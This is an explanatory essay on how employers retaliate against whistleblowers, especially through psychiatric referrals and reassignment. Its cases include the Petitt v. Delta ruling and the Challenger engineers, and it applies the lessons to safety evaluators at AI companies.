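# How institutions discredit internal dissenters, and what AI companies can learn from the record

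## Dissent, retaliation and the two ways of misjudging a warning

Employees often learn of a danger in their organisation's work before anyone outside does. When one of them speaks up, the organisation may investigate, do nothing, or retaliate. Researchers in management, law and psychology have studied these responses since the 1970s, mostly in government agencies, hospitals, factories and banks.

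An internal dissenter is a member of an organisation who objects within it to something it does or plans. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Many people are both, but an employee who argues against a new pricing plan in a meeting is only a dissenter. An employee who goes straight to a regulator is a whistleblower but not an internal dissenter, because she has not objected inside the organisation.

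Some early scholars used the word "whistleblower" only for people who went to outsiders. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management researchers Near and Miceli included people who reported internally, arguing that a complaint to anyone may already threaten the people in charge. They also included employees whose job is to report problems, such as a Defense Department auditor who alleged a forced transfer after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. Safety testers at AI companies are likewise employed to report problems.

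Retaliation means harming someone because they reported or objected. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for the member states, covers omissions as well as acts, and threats as well as completed harm. Motive is hard to prove, because transfers and bad reviews are ordinary events in working life and a manager who wants to punish someone can usually find a pretext. The directive therefore requires the employer to prove that it had proper grounds once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm.

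In a hypothetical case, an evaluator who tests models before release at an AI company notices a version number in a log. The company seems to have run its biological-weapons tests on an older version of the model than the one it will release on Friday. She writes to the head of release that the tests do not cover the product.

The head of release can answer her by having someone compare the version numbers, which takes an hour. That person writes back either that she is right and the tests will run again, or that a colleague has already repeated them on the final version, with the results attached. The head of release can also ignore her, leaving the email unread, and the model ships on Friday. Or he can discredit her without having anyone compare the version numbers. He tells two colleagues that she has seemed overwrought since the company cancelled her project, and asks the personnel department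 whether someone should check on her.

Whether a company ignores an employee's warning or discredits her, it remains equally ignorant of what it is about to release. But if the company only ignores her, she can send her email again or send it to somebody else, whereas once her colleagues think she is unwell, a second email counts against her.

Near and Miceli proposed that an organisation with much more power over a whistleblower than she has over it may lose least by discrediting her charge. They offered this for others to test, and described the empirical literature at the time as "sparse". They also took management's difficulty seriously. A whistleblower may bring valuable information, but an organisation that condones every challenge to its managers' right to decide may cease to function.

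### Forms of retaliation

The directive's list of prohibited reprisals has fifteen entries, many of them variations on a few methods. Dismissal removes the person and, usually, her access to the evidence. Retaliatory reassignment moves her to other duties, another place or an empty role, and it can look mild because her salary may continue. Isolation, in which colleagues stop inviting her to meetings or copying her on email, leaves few documents behind. Poor reviews build a file that can later justify a dismissal. Counter-accusation is the search for an unrelated offence, such as an irregular expense claim or a breach of a confidentiality rule. Even if the offence is real, pursuing it is retaliation when the employer would have overlooked it in anyone else.

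The last item on the list, "psychiatric or medical referrals", is part of a wider practice called psychiatric labelling, which means treating a report as a symptom of its author's mental state. A manager can do this informally, as in the remark about the overwrought evaluator, or by ordering a fitness-for-duty examination, which is a medical or psychiatric assessment of whether someone can safely do the job.

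Unlike the other methods, a psychiatric label discredits everything the evaluator says. If the company fires her, her email about the version numbers is as true or false as it was before, and a colleague can still pursue it. A counter-accusation damages her credibility as a witness, but it concerns a particular act, and she can contest it with records. If her report is a symptom, however, she needs treatment and the report needs no reply, and the same applies to anything she reported earlier or reports later. Her efforts to clear herself also seem to confirm the label, because her persistence looks like obsession, her complaint that managers are acting against her looks like paranoia, and her distress looks like the illness.

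This reasoning is bad even where the diagnosis is correct. An evaluator with a mental illness can still read version numbers, and the company can't learn anything about its log by examining the evaluator. An employer may have good grounds to ask whether a pilot or an armed guard is fit to work, but whether that person's warning is right is a separate question. Still, the stereotype has been durable enough that one of the two research questions in *Whistle-Blowing* (Near and Miceli, 1996) was whether whistleblowers are really "crackpots".

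### Four outcomes

Some warnings are wrong, and an organisation that stopped work for every warning would finish little. A valid concern is a report of a real danger or breach, while a mistaken alarm is a good-faith report that turns out to be wrong. The organisation can act on either or dismiss it.

| | The organisation acts | The organisation dismisses the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid concern** | The danger ends or shrinks. The organisation pays for the repair and the delay. | The danger remains, and people outside may bear it. If harm follows, the files show that the organisation had notice. |
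| **Mistaken alarm** | Staff lose time, a release may slip, and innocent colleagues may come under suspicion. | The organisation saves the cost of a check. It happens to be right, but has no way of knowing that. |

A manager can misjudge a warning by dismissing a valid concern or by acting on a false alarm, and these mistakes differ in when their consequences appear and who bears them. If the head of release postpones a launch for a week over nothing, everybody sees the delay and he has to explain it. If he releases a model that nobody tested properly, there may be no harm, or there may be enormous harm that comes later and falls partly on strangers. A manager who weighs only the consequences he expects to answer for will therefore dismiss too many warnings, even if he means well.

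The choice is usually less stark than the table suggests, because "acts" covers everything from comparing two numbers to cancelling a product. In the invented case, an hour's work shows which row the warning belongs in, and nobody has to decide about Friday until that work is done. Other concerns are harder to check. A worry that a model might deceive its users in some future setting may take months to investigate, and the result may still be unclear. The organisation then has to choose which error to risk.

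### Honest error, reasonable belief and the chilling effect

A mistaken alarm differs from a knowingly false report. Suppose a colleague had rerun the tests on the final version and stored the results where the evaluator could not see them. The evaluator's warning would have been wrong, but still a sensible conclusion from the log she had. If she had read the new results and sent the email anyway, she would have been lying.

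In many places, the law separates these cases with a reasonable belief standard, which protects someone who reports a concern if the belief was reasonable at the time, even if it later proves false. The explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's directive tie the test to the circumstances and information available to the person when they reported. Motive is irrelevant, so an evaluator who dislikes the head of release has the same protection as one who admires him. The evaluator needs reasonable suspicion rather than proof, but unsubstantiated rumour is not enough.

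The contrast between honesty and lying tends to obscure people who sincerely believe a claim without reasonable grounds. An employee might, for example, report something heard third-hand without checking a log that was one click away. The directive does not protect such a person against retaliation, because it requires reasonable grounds. But the penalties that member states must provide for false reports would not apply either, since they cover only people who knew that what they reported was false.

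People who raise mistaken concerns need protection too, because the evaluator cannot know which row of the table she is in when she writes her email. She is writing to find out. If the company protects her only when she turns out to be right, she has to risk her job on the result of an investigation that has not begun. It is then safer for her to wait until she is certain, and by that time the model may have shipped. A rule against mistaken alarms therefore also suppresses valid concerns, probably the early ones first.

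Her colleagues will draw the same lesson. The chilling effect is the fall in reporting among people who see a reporter punished or expect it to happen. In Near and Miceli's account, which draws on learning theory, employees come to treat new wrongdoing as a signal not to act if past reports met with retaliation. The effect is hard for managers to detect because they receive no reports whether staff are afraid to report or have nothing to report.

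People seem to stay quiet because they doubt that reporting will achieve anything, as well as because they fear retaliation. In a 1981 survey of American federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 per cent of respondents said the likelihood of achieving something was one of their two most important motives for reporting, while about 40 per cent chose protection from retaliation. In Near and Miceli's own studies with colleagues, people were more willing to complain again if they perceived a change in managers' attitudes, and their willingness was not closely related to retaliation. All these people were reporting on their own motives, which is weak evidence about what they would do. Still, the findings suggest that a company could end all retaliation and still hear few concerns if it never responded to them.

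### Why the question is pressing for AI companies

Much of the evidence about what a new AI model can do, and about how carefully its developer tested it, sits with the developer's own staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor, observes that outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses or is obliged to disclose. It adds that a company can create a clear risk by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law, whereas many whistleblower protections cover only reports of violations. The invented evaluator could easily be warning of a risk that breaks no law. The American Whistleblower Protection Act does cover warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its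 First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That paper favours a bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, that would apply the same standard to AI workers. Three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allege both pretext and a chilling effect, and the company denies retaliating, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo Jingnan, 2026).

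### Kinds of evidence

Courts and public inquiries come closest to establishing why an employer acted as it did, because they can compel documents and cross-examine the managers involved. But their findings can't show how common a practice is, because other disputes are settled or dropped before reaching them.

Measuring frequency requires surveys of whole workforces. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) draws on questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. This design includes people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, who don't appear in court records, and allows them to be compared with those who reported it. Observers were more likely to report when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. However, respondents decide for themselves what counts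 as wrongdoing or retaliation, and the survey doesn't include the employer's side.

Collections of known cases cover far fewer people in far more detail. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and filled in 58 fields on each. They acknowledge that the lists favour famous people whose reports succeeded. Only 13 per cent of the sample sought anonymity, which they attribute to the sampling, since anonymous sources are less likely to become well known. More than 40 per cent were worried about retaliation but reported anyway. The sample provides little evidence of how many others the same fear stopped.

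Experiments can address that causal question. A researcher randomly assigns some groups to a condition in which dissenters face punishment, then counts who speaks up. These experiments are less realistic than a workplace, because laboratory volunteers aren't risking their careers or homes.

None of these methods shows well how often the people who raise alarms are right. Company hotline records come closer because they give a substantiation rate, which is the share of investigated reports that the investigator finds at least partly true. However, the investigator often works for the organisation under suspicion, and an unsubstantiated report may be true even though nobody could prove it. Evaluations of whether a law or procedure made any difference can mislead in a similar way, because people may file more complaints of retaliation under a protection they trust than under one they have given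 up on.

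## Psychiatric labelling: what courts and inquiries found

Karlene Petitt's dispute with Delta Air Lines is one of the best documented cases in which an employer ordered a psychiatric examination after a safety warning. Petitt was a first officer who had flown for almost forty years, held ratings for eight models of airliner and was studying for a doctorate on airline safety culture. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020), a ruling by administrative law judge Scott Morris. He heard nine days of evidence, read the managers' emails and asked some of the questions himself.

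### Petitt's report and the referral

In November 2015 Petitt attended a safety conference where Delta's chief executive, Richard Anderson, said that any employee could stop the airline for safety reasons. She wrote to her regional director, Phil Davis, that in practice managers punished people who took problems to senior management. She also asked to meet the two executives who ran flight operations, Steve Dickson and Jim Graham. Her email reached Graham on 9 November, and the same day he suggested to a colleague that Delta consider "whether a Section 15 is appropriate".

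Section 15 of the pilots' union contract lets Delta order a fitness-for-duty examination. Graham reasoned that if Petitt could not "embrace and understand the reasons behind our actions", she might also make poor decisions in flight. A week later he told Dickson that she could be a candidate for the examination "if she continues to see herself as the victim". He had no complaint about her flying. When lawyers later asked which past incidents had worried him, he could name only a blog post and a page from a Delta handbook that she had posted on an internet forum. Around this time, a union representative in Seattle warned her that submitting a safety report might lead to a Section 15 examination.

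She submitted the 43-page report on 28 January 2016. It alleged, among many other things, that pilots flew while fatigued, that Delta's training manuals contained errors and that someone had falsified training records. Graham testified that he found her credible, saw no sign of impairment and decided that Delta must investigate everything in the report.

Delta sorted her allegations into safety matters, personal grievances and questions of policy, and sent Kelley Nabors, an equal opportunity manager, to interview her about the grievances. Nabors had never handled a case from flight operations. Chris Puckett, a lawyer in Delta's labour relations department, wrote the questions, several of which concerned falsified records and tired pilots. These were safety matters, and Nabors knew too little about flying to follow the answers.

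The two women talked for three hours in a hotel lobby on 8 March and later disagreed about most of what happened. Nabors said that Petitt was tearful and afraid that somebody would hurt her, and that she had left documents with her mother to pass to the news media if anything happened. Petitt replied that her eyes had watered once, at the start, that by a "target" on her back she had meant a threat to her career, and that her mother proofreads most of what she writes. Morris believed Petitt, partly because Nabors was evasive under cross-examination and none of the witnesses who knew Petitt described anything similar. But he accepted that Nabors had left the meeting with concerns, and added that some paranoia would have been reasonable in a pilot who had just accused a large airline.

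Delta took nine days to decide. Puckett heard Nabors's account on 10 March and thought it raised a question about Petitt's mental fitness. Delta's director of health services, Thomas Faulkner, was responsible for choosing the examiner, but Puckett emailed David Altman, a Chicago psychiatrist with whom he and Faulkner had worked before. Delta's staff told Altman that Petitt had memory problems, by which they meant that she kept raising subjects managers thought they had settled, such as the rules on wearing her uniform in public.

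On 17 March Graham met Nabors, Faulkner and the lawyers, with Altman on the phone. Graham estimated that Faulkner recommended the examination about ten minutes after Nabors gave her account. Nobody had asked Petitt or her supervisor, Davis, for their accounts. Davis testified that he had never considered referring her for an examination.

Faulkner first met Petitt in late April, after he had offered Altman the job. He saw no sign of mental illness and told her the affair might be a misunderstanding, but he let the process continue. "We don't want a smoking hole," he said at the hearing. His position deserves some sympathy, because he had two contradictory accounts and no way of choosing between them. He also had a personal reason to continue, since he would have to answer for it if he stopped the process and she crashed, whereas the burden of an unnecessary examination would fall on her.

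### The diagnosis and the examinations that contradicted it

Under the contract, Delta could give the examiner only medically relevant information that came from doctors or clinics. Instead, Puckett and Davis flew to Chicago and spent a day taking Altman through a binder that held Petitt's harassment complaint, her emails to two chief executives and the safety report itself. Puckett supplied no medical records. Altman then interviewed Petitt three times, the first time for six hours without a break. He relied heavily on Nabors's four-paragraph statement but never spoke to Nabors or showed Petitt the statement. He also didn't contact Petitt's husband or the doctor who had regularly certified her as fit to fly.

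In December 2016 Altman delivered a 366-page report, for which Delta paid him more than $73,000. He diagnosed bipolar disorder, which bars a pilot from flying. One of his signs of mania was that Petitt had addressed Ed Bastian, the incoming chief executive, as "Ed". Bastian had signed an email to her that way less than a month earlier. Another was that she had offered Graham an envelope and joked that it contained a bill. By her account, it contained a thank-you note. Altman also noted that she had once attended night school and worked in her husband's business while raising three children under three, which he called "well beyond what any woman I've ever met could do". He maintained that he had judged her behaviour and the form of her safety writing, and that the content of the writing had mattered little. Morris remarked that he seemed to have confused an industrious mother with a manic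 one, and gave his opinion very little weight.

The contract allowed Petitt a second opinion at her own expense. She went to the Mayo Clinic, where a panel of nine doctors concluded unanimously in February 2017 that she did not have bipolar disorder and had never had any psychiatric disorder. The clinic charged her $3,300.

A neutral third examiner then had to settle the matter, and the two sides took until July to agree on one. During those months Delta's lawyers drafted letters for Altman to send to the Mayo doctors. Graham warned Petitt that Altman's diagnosis would become final unless she made her doctors cooperate within thirty days. The psychiatrist the two sides chose, Andrew Huff, cleared her in August and again, after further evaluation, on 2 September 2017. Delta reinstated her later that month, a year and a half after grounding her.

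Delta told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, about the bipolar diagnosis only after the Mayo Clinic had contradicted it. Morris found the timing damning. If Delta believed Petitt was dangerous, it had left her free for months to fly any aircraft but its own. Delta's witnesses replied that the contract kept the FAA out of the process to protect pilots' licences. That is a respectable reason for silence, but Delta went to the FAA before the process was over, just when it had begun to favour Petitt. The FAA reviewed the file and confirmed in August 2017 that she was eligible to fly.

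Delta's conduct suggests that a company can use an employee's warnings while discrediting her. In July 2016, between her second and third interviews with Altman, the FAA gave Delta findings on flight and duty time that supported her complaint that the airline was breaking a safety rule in how it moved pilots between airports. Delta also hired an outside auditor, changed some manuals and, a few weeks after grounding her, invited her to present her report to its managers.

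### The ruling and the remedy

Petitt filed a complaint under AIR21, a federal law that protects airline workers who report safety violations. The department's investigators dismissed it in 2018 for lack of evidence, and she asked for a hearing before a judge. Under the law, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed in some way to the employer's action. If she does, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

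Morris ruled for Petitt in December 2020. His main evidence was Graham's emails, which show that a manager was considering a psychiatric examination four months before the interview that supposedly prompted it. Delta also changed its explanation. It first said the interview was the only reason, but Graham testified that Petitt's earlier conduct "solidified" his decision and that some of what worried him was evident in the safety report. Morris concluded that Puckett had largely orchestrated the process and that Faulkner was "a pawn". He found "manipulation of a process to achieve a desired outcome", but no knowing conspiracy.

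The finding is narrower than some headlines suggested. Morris called Nabors's statement and Altman's advice strong factors in the referral, but called Petitt's reports only "a" factor. Petitt won because her reports contributed to the referral and Delta could not show that it would have ordered the examination without them. She did not have to prove that they were the only or main reason.

Petitt asked for $30 million, but Morris had no power to punish Delta financially and rejected that figure, along with her claims for lost overtime and profit sharing. He ordered the airline to pay her at least the top first officer's wage until she turned 65 and to restore the holiday she had used, or pay her $52,522 for it. He also awarded her $500,000 in compensation and told Delta to publish the judgment, according to AVweb's *Tribunal Rules Delta ‘Retaliated’ Against Pilot For Safety Report*.

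Delta appealed, but the U.S. Department of Labor's review board upheld the finding of retaliation in March 2022, according to a later department order (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). In June, Morris told the airline to send the decision to its 13,500 pilots, according to eTurboNews' *Delta Airlines ordered to settle with whistleblower*. The parties settled for $500,000 in October, Flying reported in *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns*.

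According to The Columbian's *Delta weaponized mental health rules against a pilot. She fought back*, Delta admitted no wrongdoing and disciplined nobody, and Altman gave up his medical licence in 2020 rather than face charges. Morris's ruling gives a more limited account, in which Altman agreed to inactive status, without admitting anything, after an Illinois investigation concerning a different pilot.

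### Police, tax offices and courts

Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York police officer, secretly recorded supervisors in his Brooklyn precinct pressing officers to meet quotas. He also alleged that the precinct was playing down crime reports. In October 2009 he took his claims to the department's investigators. On 31 October he went home early, saying he felt ill. Senior officers entered his flat that evening, declared him emotionally disturbed and took him to a hospital, which held him on psychiatric grounds for six days.

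The police said they were worried about Schoolcraft because he had left his post and was not answering his telephone. Earlier that year, after a police psychologist assessed him, they had taken his gun and put him on desk duty. An internal police report later supported his allegations about the crime figures. The city settled his lawsuit for $600,000 in 2015, so no jury decided why the officers had taken him away. The hospital's doctors did not work for the police, but part of what they knew about Schoolcraft came from the officers who brought him in.

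Tax investigators in Frankfurt objected to a 2001 instruction that restricted which suspicious transfers abroad they could pursue. Their superiors moved several of them to other work. The state of Hesse later sent four of them to the same psychiatrist, who declared them permanently unfit for service in reports with strikingly similar wording, and the state retired them in mid-career. He used the term "querulous", which German psychiatry has used for people who complain obsessively. A professional tribunal for doctors fined him in 2009 for breaching professional standards in these reports, and a civil court later ordered him to pay damages to the four investigators. These rulings concerned the quality of his work and did not settle whether officials had set out to get rid of troublesome investigators. The members of a parliamentary inquiry divided over that question along party lines.

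Gustl Mollath's case in Bavaria is often cited alongside these cases, although he did not work for the bank he accused. His wife did, and he alleged that she and her colleagues were moving clients' untaxed money to Switzerland. She accused him of assaulting her. In 2006 a Nuremberg court found him not criminally responsible and committed him to a psychiatric hospital, treating his claims about the money as part of a delusion. The bank's own auditors had concluded in 2003 that every claim of his that they could check was true, but their report became public only after he had been confined for years.

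Mollath, who had been right about the bank, won a retrial and his release in 2013. In 2014 the new court acquitted him and found that there had been no grounds for confining him. It also found that he had attacked his wife, and it could not rule out that he had been mentally ill at the time.

Petitt's lawyer called her evaluation a "Soviet-style psychiatric examination", The Columbian reports. The Soviet Union confined political critics in psychiatric hospitals with no fixed release date, mostly between the 1960s and the 1980s. Its psychiatrists often diagnosed "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of schizophrenia with few of the usual symptoms, and could count a wish to reform society as a sign of it. When a commission in Tashkent found the dissident general Pyotr Grigorenko sane in 1969, the authorities sent him to an institute in Moscow that found him ill. An employer can also look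 for a doctor who will give the diagnosis it wants, but it cannot lock up the employee, forbid her to consult the Mayo Clinic or control the judge who hears her complaint. Schoolcraft and Mollath were confined because police officers and courts have powers that an airline lacks.

### Examiners who depend on the employer

Some of the earliest testimony about such referrals comes from Donald Soeken, a social worker at a Public Health Service clinic in Washington whose job included assessing federal employees sent by their bosses. After some months, he decided that most of them were not mentally ill (Turner, 2021, *Donald Ray Soeken*). They had clashed with their managers, and many had reported something.

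The agencies had a practical motive, because dismissing a federal employee was difficult. They could retire one on psychiatric grounds quite easily, and the employee might not realise what was happening. Soeken described a secretary at the Department of Transportation who had reported padded overtime claims. After an examination, she was diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, lost her job and received a disability pension of $300 a month. Gladys Spellman, a member of Congress from Maryland, had received complaints from other federal workers that their agencies were using examinations to force them out. She opened hearings in 1978, and Soeken testified on 28 February. The government later restricted such examinations by regulation.

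Soeken's testimony is credible because he was criticising a system he worked in. But he saw only the people whom agencies sent to him, so he could not say how many referrals across the government were improper. Turner's profile of him is admiring, relies largely on Soeken's own recollections and appeared on a site that campaigns for whistleblowers. Turner also writes that Soeken judged the secretary to be healthy after reading her personnel files, which are weak evidence of either mental health or illness.

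Jean Lennane, an Australian psychiatrist who led an association of whistleblowers, called doctors who examine employees for employers "hired guns". An employer can get the finding it wants even from an honest doctor. Suppose that, of ten conscientious psychiatrists, two would find an illness in a borderline case and eight would not. An employer that knows their past opinions can pick one of the two, who may sincerely believe everything in the resulting report. Morris suspected that Delta had done something similar by selecting Altman because his earlier opinions tended to support management.

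### The common sequence

These cases differ in country, decade and severity, but the employment cases follow much the same sequence. An employee reports a problem or objects to an instruction. Somebody then complains that she is tearful, obsessive or unable to let things go. The employer refers her for an examination, chooses the examiner and tells him what to worry about. His report stays with her even if other doctors later contradict it. Not every case includes every step. For example, the police briefed Schoolcraft's hospital doctors but did not choose them. Blake Lemoine claimed that people at Google questioned his sanity. If he is right, managers can discredit an employee in this way without ordering an examination.

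The complaint about manner is the turning point. At Delta, it let several people share a decision without any of them taking full responsibility for it. Graham, the manager, testified that he had followed the advice of Faulkner, the company doctor. Faulkner relied on Nabors's statement and deferred to Altman, the psychiatrist, who relied on Nabors and on what Delta's lawyer had given him. Much of the agreement an outsider would see among the three men was based on four paragraphs about a conversation in a hotel lobby.

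A psychiatric referral can continue to harm an employee after she is cleared. Petitt had to explain her case to fellow pilots when she returned, and people brought up the referral when she ran for a union post. Morris judged that Delta had permanently damaged her reputation in aviation and that she had almost no chance of promotion, even though nine doctors at the Mayo Clinic, a neutral psychiatrist and the FAA had all found her fit to fly.

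### When an examination is justified

Employers of pilots and police officers have a serious safety argument for requiring psychiatric evaluations. In March 2015, a year before Petitt's referral, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Delta asked Morris to imagine what would have followed if Graham had ignored his medical director and something similar had happened.

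Morris replied that Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, had no prior warning about its co-pilot. In fact, the co-pilot had told Lufthansa's flight school about an episode of depression in 2009, though the airline did not know that doctors had recently signed him off work. This history supports Delta's general point, since real warnings can be old, partial and easy to explain away, and an airline that waits for certainty may wait too long. John Nance, an aviation analyst who testified for Petitt, agreed that an airline must look into concerns about a pilot's mental health even if it ends up clearing the pilot. Morris also called the Section 15 process "a valuable and needed tool" when airlines use it properly.

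Proper use differs from what happened to Petitt in several ways. Graham described one when he testified that mental health evaluations normally follow something that managers have seen in a pilot's flying or training. An employer with a legitimate worry should be able to say what the employee did and why it makes the job dangerous. Delta argued that a pilot who misunderstood its social media policy might also misunderstand something in the cockpit, but almost any disagreement with management would meet that standard. Danger is usually even harder to show in an office job. The evaluator in the earlier example writes emails about version numbers, and her employer would struggle to explain how she might hurt anyone.

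The timing of a proposed examination also matters. If a manager proposes it before the alleged symptoms appear, they cannot have been his original reason. Giving the employee a chance to reply is as important. Showing Nabors's statement to Petitt in March 2016 would have taken Delta a few days, during which it could have kept Petitt off the roster as a precaution. Petitt testified that she would have gone back to the hotel to find the front-desk staff and ask for the security recordings. She did not see the statement until ten months later.

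A legitimate examination also depends on what the examiner receives and who supplies it. If the question is medical, the file should contain medical records and accounts of the employee's behaviour from people who work with her, including those who think she is well. It should not come from a lawyer handling her complaint. Delta's contract was sound in this respect because it limited what the company could tell the examiner and provided for second and third opinions. The later opinions eventually saved Petitt's career, but she had to find and pay for the first of them herself while using up her leave.

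The employer also has to keep investigating the warning, whatever it thinks of the person who gave it. Delta did this in part, but Nabors never finished her inquiry into the complaints she had been sent to discuss, and Morris wondered why nobody at Delta had taken it over.

### Cases that never reach a court

Without the hearing, the record in Petitt's case would show only that a personnel manager reported worrying behaviour, a company doctor recommended an examination and a psychiatrist diagnosed a disqualifying illness. A justified referral would leave the same record. Graham's emails and witnesses' sworn testimony distinguished her case from such a referral, but the department's investigators had already dismissed her complaint before a judge considered either.

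One ruling does not show how many of Delta's other referrals were sound. Faulkner had taken part in about two dozen Section 15 cases since 1998, most of them about alcohol or drugs, and only two pilots had gone on to a second examiner. Petitt was the first pilot either he or Puckett could remember Delta returning to flying after a mental health referral. The others may all have been ill, or some may have been healthy but were deterred by the expense or accepted a pension and left.

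The famous cases are also unusual in that they tend to end with a doctor declaring the whistleblower sane. An employee who has a mental illness and is also right about the danger has a much weaker lawsuit and makes a less attractive news story. Mollath may come closest to being such a case, but he was not reporting on his employer. Court records cannot show how many such employees there are or what became of their warnings.

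## Reassignment and isolation: cases, and how courts judge them

An employer can move an employee to another job without involving a doctor, and often without giving a written reason. An employee who keeps her salary has little financial loss to show a court, and she still has to work with the people she would be accusing. On paper, a retaliatory reassignment can look the same as one made because a project has ended or two colleagues can't get on, and even the employee may struggle to describe it. Allan McDonald, an engineer who lost his staff after the Challenger accident, told investigators, "I was not demoted." When their chairman replied that it sounded as if he had been, McDonald said, "I felt like it."

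### McDonald and Boisjoly at Morton Thiokol

Morton Thiokol built the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. On the evening of 27 January 1986, its engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning because the cold might stop the rubber seals in the booster joints from working. Managers overruled them. A joint leaked and seven people died. McDonald, who directed the booster motor project and was at the launch site, had refused to sign the approval. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, and his colleague Arnold Thompson had argued against the launch.

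The engineers described the dispute to a presidential commission in February. According to McDonald's 2 May testimony, in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, a general manager took him off the project after he first testified, on 14 February, and assigned him to scheduling. He said that his staff went to a man who used to work for him, that he too reported to that man for a while, and that nobody gave him a reason for the changes.

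A new general manager, Ed Dorsey, then made McDonald director of special projects, reporting directly to Dorsey. But McDonald could not go back to NASA's centre in Huntsville, where he had been working full time on the investigation. When Thiokol proposed a repair he had devised, nobody invited him to the meeting, and he had to borrow a copy of the presentation. He learned in a hallway that colleagues had produced failure analyses without sending them to him.

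Boisjoly's isolation was harder to detect because Thiokol gave him a title, seal coordinator. The company also told him how important he was to the redesign. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, his Online Ethics Center account, he writes that others presented his technical material to NASA, sometimes after changing it without telling him. In mid-April he realised that the company had been keeping him away from NASA for about a month. He writes that Ed Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace operations, had ordered this, and that the title gave the company an answer if anybody asked about him.

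Boisjoly was aggrieved and telling his own story, but the company's denials do not refute his main point. "We haven't demoted anyone," Garrison told a commission member, though he agreed that the company had changed many people's duties, the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* reported. He later assured two senators that Thiokol had not meant to punish the engineers. One of the senators said it was clear that the company wanted no "friction points" with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*. In June, Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, similarly told a House committee that the company wanted McDonald to have less direct contact with NASA because he had spoken harshly about the agency during the investigation.

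A supplier understandably wants to keep its main customer happy. But even if this explanation is right and nobody bore McDonald a grudge, Thiokol still moved him because of what he had told investigators.

### What Congress did

William Rogers, who chaired the commission, told a Thiokol vice president at the May hearing that the two engineers should be promoted. The commission published the transcript about a week later. On 14 May Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from NASA contracts until it was determined how the company had treated the whistleblowers. More than thirty senators signed a letter of protest, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Locke made matters worse by telling the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the commission had reported, because the company did not pay people "to wander around the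 country gossiping". He later apologised.

Thiokol relented, making McDonald a vice president and putting him in charge of redesigning the joints, according to obituaries from The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) and Michigan Public (2021). But Boisjoly wrote that McDonald only got his old job back and did not really head the redesign. The accounts may describe different times, since McDonald was still titled director in mid-June, when Locke told the House committee that his task force would lead the work. The redesigned joints flew successfully in 1988, and McDonald stayed until 2001.

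A later U.S. Army article, *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster*, reports that both houses passed Markey's resolution and that this made McDonald the only American whose job an act of Congress has restored. But the Congressional Record's index entry *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists the resolution, remarks about it on two days in May, and no vote. McDonald's reinstatement therefore seems to have come from publicity and the threat of lost contracts, which few dissenters have to help them.

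It was not enough for Boisjoly. Some colleagues thought the witnesses were damaging the company, and Boisjoly writes that Locke made it sound as if he and McDonald were on probation. Thiokol had not dismissed him, but he stopped work in July 1986, went on extended sick leave and then received disability benefit at 60 per cent of his salary.

### Clement at the Interior Department

Joel Clement directed the policy analysis office at the US Interior Department and worked on the danger climate change posed to Alaska Native villages. He spoke about it publicly, including at a United Nations event in June 2017. POGO's *Lawmakers Question Interior Secretary Over Whistleblower Reassignment* reports that six days later the department moved him to the office that collects royalties from oil, gas and coal companies.

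Clement had no training in auditing. According to a letter from his supporters, published by Georgetown Law (2018), nobody consulted him beforehand, he had no staff and his new post did not appear on the office's organisation chart. A month later he still had no duties. On 19 July he filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers.

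However, *Government scientist sidelined over climate views* (Research Professional News, 2017) reported that Clement was one of about 50 senior employees whom the department told on the same day that they would be moving. The new administration's general reshuffle could explain why the department moved him, but not why it sent a climate policy specialist to an accounting office that had nothing for him to do. Clement told South Carolina Public Radio (2017) that he hoped the investigation would get him his old job back. He later left the department.

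### Whether a transfer is serious enough

Suppose ten days after the evaluator's email about the version numbers, her company moves her to a team that writes manuals for its internal software. She keeps her pay and grade but loses access to unreleased models and her seat at release meetings. A court would have to decide whether the move is bad enough to count as retaliation, and whether her email contributed to it.

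The leading American case on how serious a reassignment must be to count as retaliation is *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard in Memphis, where she was the only woman in her department. After she complained of sexual harassment, the railway disciplined her supervisor but also moved her from the forklift to ordinary track work, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The railway could reasonably argue that it had merely given her the work it hired her to do, since her job classification had been "track laborer" from the start. But the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, pointed out in its brief that track work was less skilled and more arduous.

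White won. The Court asked whether the employer's act might have "dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination", as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rules That Unlawful Retaliation Under Title VII May Include Actions*. She did not need to show that she had lost pay or rank, and a court does not have to measure how upset she was. Not every transfer is retaliation, since much depends on the circumstances.

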